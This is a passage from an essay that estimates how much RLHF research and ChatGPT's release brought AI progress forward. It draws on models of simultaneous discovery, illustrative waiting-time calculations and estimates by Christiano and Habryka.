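The formula gives 184 apples with two people reaching for them and 61 with three. This is close to Merton's count of 179 discoveries made independently by two people and 51 by three. The formula also leaves 368 apples that nobody reaches for. The match is weak evidence for the model, since Price could choose the number of apples and nobody can count missed discoveries. Still, the model shows that a long list of simultaneous discoveries is compatible with many other ideas going unexplored for years.

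Another weakness of lists like Merton's is that historians compile them by looking for coincidences. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein avoided this in *Scooped!* (2025) by studying structural biology, where teams register their results in a shared database before publishing. The database let them identify teams that lost a race to describe the same protein. The losers were only slightly less likely to publish than the winners, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. If that holds in machine learning, a university group that had nearly finished its own version of RLHF would probably have published it anyway. But Hill and Stein could see only teams that had almost finished, so their results don't contradict Merton's point about people who give up early. Companies may also keep their results secret.

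How well this research fits RLHF depends on how broadly one describes the discovery. Training a text system on a learned model of human judgement was clearly a simultaneous discovery, since the Darmstadt group and OpenAI published their versions in the same month. But there is no record of a second group independently using that method to turn a large, general language model into an assistant. Structural biologists also know in advance which proteins are worth describing, whereas someone at OpenAI had to decide that human feedback was worth years of work. Finally, the historical studies examine whether anyone in the world would have made a discovery, which is much more likely than one particular company making it by a certain date.

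### A calculation for illustration

Suppose that an outside laboratory has a 20% chance each year of producing a working version of RLHF. This number is invented. If p is the chance of success in a year, the average wait is 1/p, so with one laboratory the wait is five years. With n independent laboratories, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For three laboratories, this is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and the average wait falls to about two years.

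The drop from five years to two depends on the laboratories' chances being independent. Suppose instead that they are all waiting for the same thing, such as a language model good enough to be worth directing, and that it has a 20% chance of arriving each year. Once it arrives, they all succeed. Each laboratory still has a 20% chance per year, but the expected wait is five years however many laboratories there are.

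GPT-3 was roughly this kind of trigger. Before 2020 few laboratories had a model that could follow varied instructions even occasionally, and afterwards they all had the same reason to want one. A trigger can also raise the chance of success. If three laboratories can do nothing until a trigger arrives after a year, and each then has a 50% chance per year, the average wait is about 2.1 years, nearly the same as in the simple case. But the wait is now largely for the trigger, so someone able to delay or advance GPT-3 by a year, as Amodei was, would move RLHF by a year as well.

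Uncertainty about the chance of success also makes the expected wait longer. Suppose the yearly chance for each laboratory is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. The average is still 20%, but the expected wait for three laboratories rises to about 4.2 years, because the wait is so long if the chance is 5%.

| Assumption | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One laboratory, 20% a year | 5 years |
| Three independent laboratories, 20% a year each | 2.0 years |
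| Three laboratories that all depend on one trigger, 20% a year | 5 years |
| Three laboratories, no chance for a year, then 50% a year each | 2.1 years |
| Three laboratories, chance equally likely to be 5% or 35% | 4.2 years |

The same arithmetic gives a rough way to weigh Habryka's argument. About two years passed between OpenAI's summarization paper and ChatGPT. If three unconnected companies had each had a 20% chance per year of building an RLHF pipeline, the chance that none of them did so in two years would be 0.8⁶, or 26%. If each had had a 50% chance per year, the figure would be under 2%. The lack of RLHF pipelines at other laboratories is therefore good evidence that RLHF was not about to appear everywhere, but it is consistent with a wait of only a few years. It is also weak evidence about what would have happened after a chatbot became popular, when every company's chances would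 have risen.

### A rough estimate of the delay

Schulman's history offers a starting point for estimating the delay at OpenAI itself. His team turned to language models in the second half of 2020. Christiano's group had needed about three years to get from Atari games to good summaries, but it spent part of that time on models that were too weak. A team that started with GPT-3 and had Schulman's experience could have avoided that problem, though it would still have had to learn how to train labelers and keep the reward model reliable. One to two years seems a fair guess for that work, which would put a result like the summarization paper's between late 2021 and late 2022.

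The delay to the product would probably have been shorter, because OpenAI took more than two years after the summarization paper to put a model trained with PPO on its API. If the work had started later, that gap could have been shorter. A product with full RLHF might then have arrived about a year late, though anything from no delay to two years is plausible.

| Who is missing from OpenAI | Likeliest source of RLHF | Rough delay to a result like that of September 2020 |
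|---|---|---|
| Christiano only | Irving and Amodei | A few months to a year |
| The RLHF teams and their leaders | Schulman's team | One to two years, or longer if GPT-3 came later too |
| Everyone with an interest in AI safety | Another laboratory | Two to four years |

These are guesses. The last row applies the calculated waits of 2.0 and 4.2 years to three outside laboratories starting in mid-2020. If imitation had kept working well enough, companies might have put off reinforcement learning even longer.

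### What the estimates in days and weeks measure

Christiano gave a rough estimate of his influence on AI progress overall, rather than on when RLHF arrived. In a footnote he added long after publishing *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. He thought this might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days, which is consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also placed himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI but outside the top 10.

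A method can arrive years late and still delay AI as a whole by only a few days. Suppose that RLHF had come two years later, and that AI progress had been only 0.5% slower in the meantime because researchers kept making models larger and improving them in other ways. AI as a whole would have been delayed by less than four days. Christiano's guess is therefore compatible with a long delay to RLHF, a short one or almost none. The guess also includes his part in training language models, so it would presumably be smaller for RLHF alone.

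Habryka and Christiano also made estimates for ChatGPT in the comments. Habryka put total 2023 AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought the amount varied by about half from year to year, and that products explained about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. His $10 billion for ChatGPT would then be 8% to 20% of the variation explained by products.

Christiano had complained that if every important event received this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total. A commenter pointed out that independent effects partly cancel out, so a hundred events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would typically move it by only $100 billion in total. Christiano's objection weakened further when he realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%, and guessed that it would bring artificial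 general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks overall. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra investment ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building general AI than most investment does, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had set off a damaging race between Google and Microsoft. Since Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, his figure for RLHF would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's would be much lower, because he thought imitation would have produced nearly the same reaction.

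OpenAI's schedule gives a rough upper limit for some of these figures. Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, partly to test its infrastructure before launching GPT-4 the following March. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of interest, as Christiano thought likely, ChatGPT brought it forward by about 15 weeks. The effect on AI progress should be smaller, since companies were already investing heavily during those weeks. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks therefore looks too high, unless ChatGPT started a race that GPT-4 would not have.

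None of this shows what would have happened without RLHF. OpenAI had also used the instruction-following group's methods on GPT-4, so both releases would have been different without RLHF. It is more useful to ask, as Christiano suggested, how much investment happened earlier and how much earlier it happened.

### Judgements from 2025 and 2026

More recent writers have tended to judge the group by ChatGPT's success. But even if RLHF was necessary for that success, as Nathan Lambert says in his 2026 textbook, Christiano's group may not have been, because others might have developed the method.

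Brockman gave Stratechery a different account of ChatGPT's success. He said he had underestimated how much people would like GPT-3.5. OpenAI had been paying about 200 testers to use the chatbot before its release, which didn't suggest it would be popular, and the older model looked full of flaws to staff who had used GPT-4. He talked about the base models and the struggle to keep the servers running, but didn't mention the researchers who had developed RLHF. The interviewer hadn't asked about them, so the omission may mean little.

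Some critics of Anthropic's founders cite Karen Hao's reporting in *Empire of AI* to argue that Amodei's circle brought a product like ChatGPT forward by years. They blame the group mainly for scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then for competing with OpenAI. Their view of fine-tuning is close to Christiano's defence, since they expect customers and regulators would have forced any company with such a product to fix the same obvious faults.
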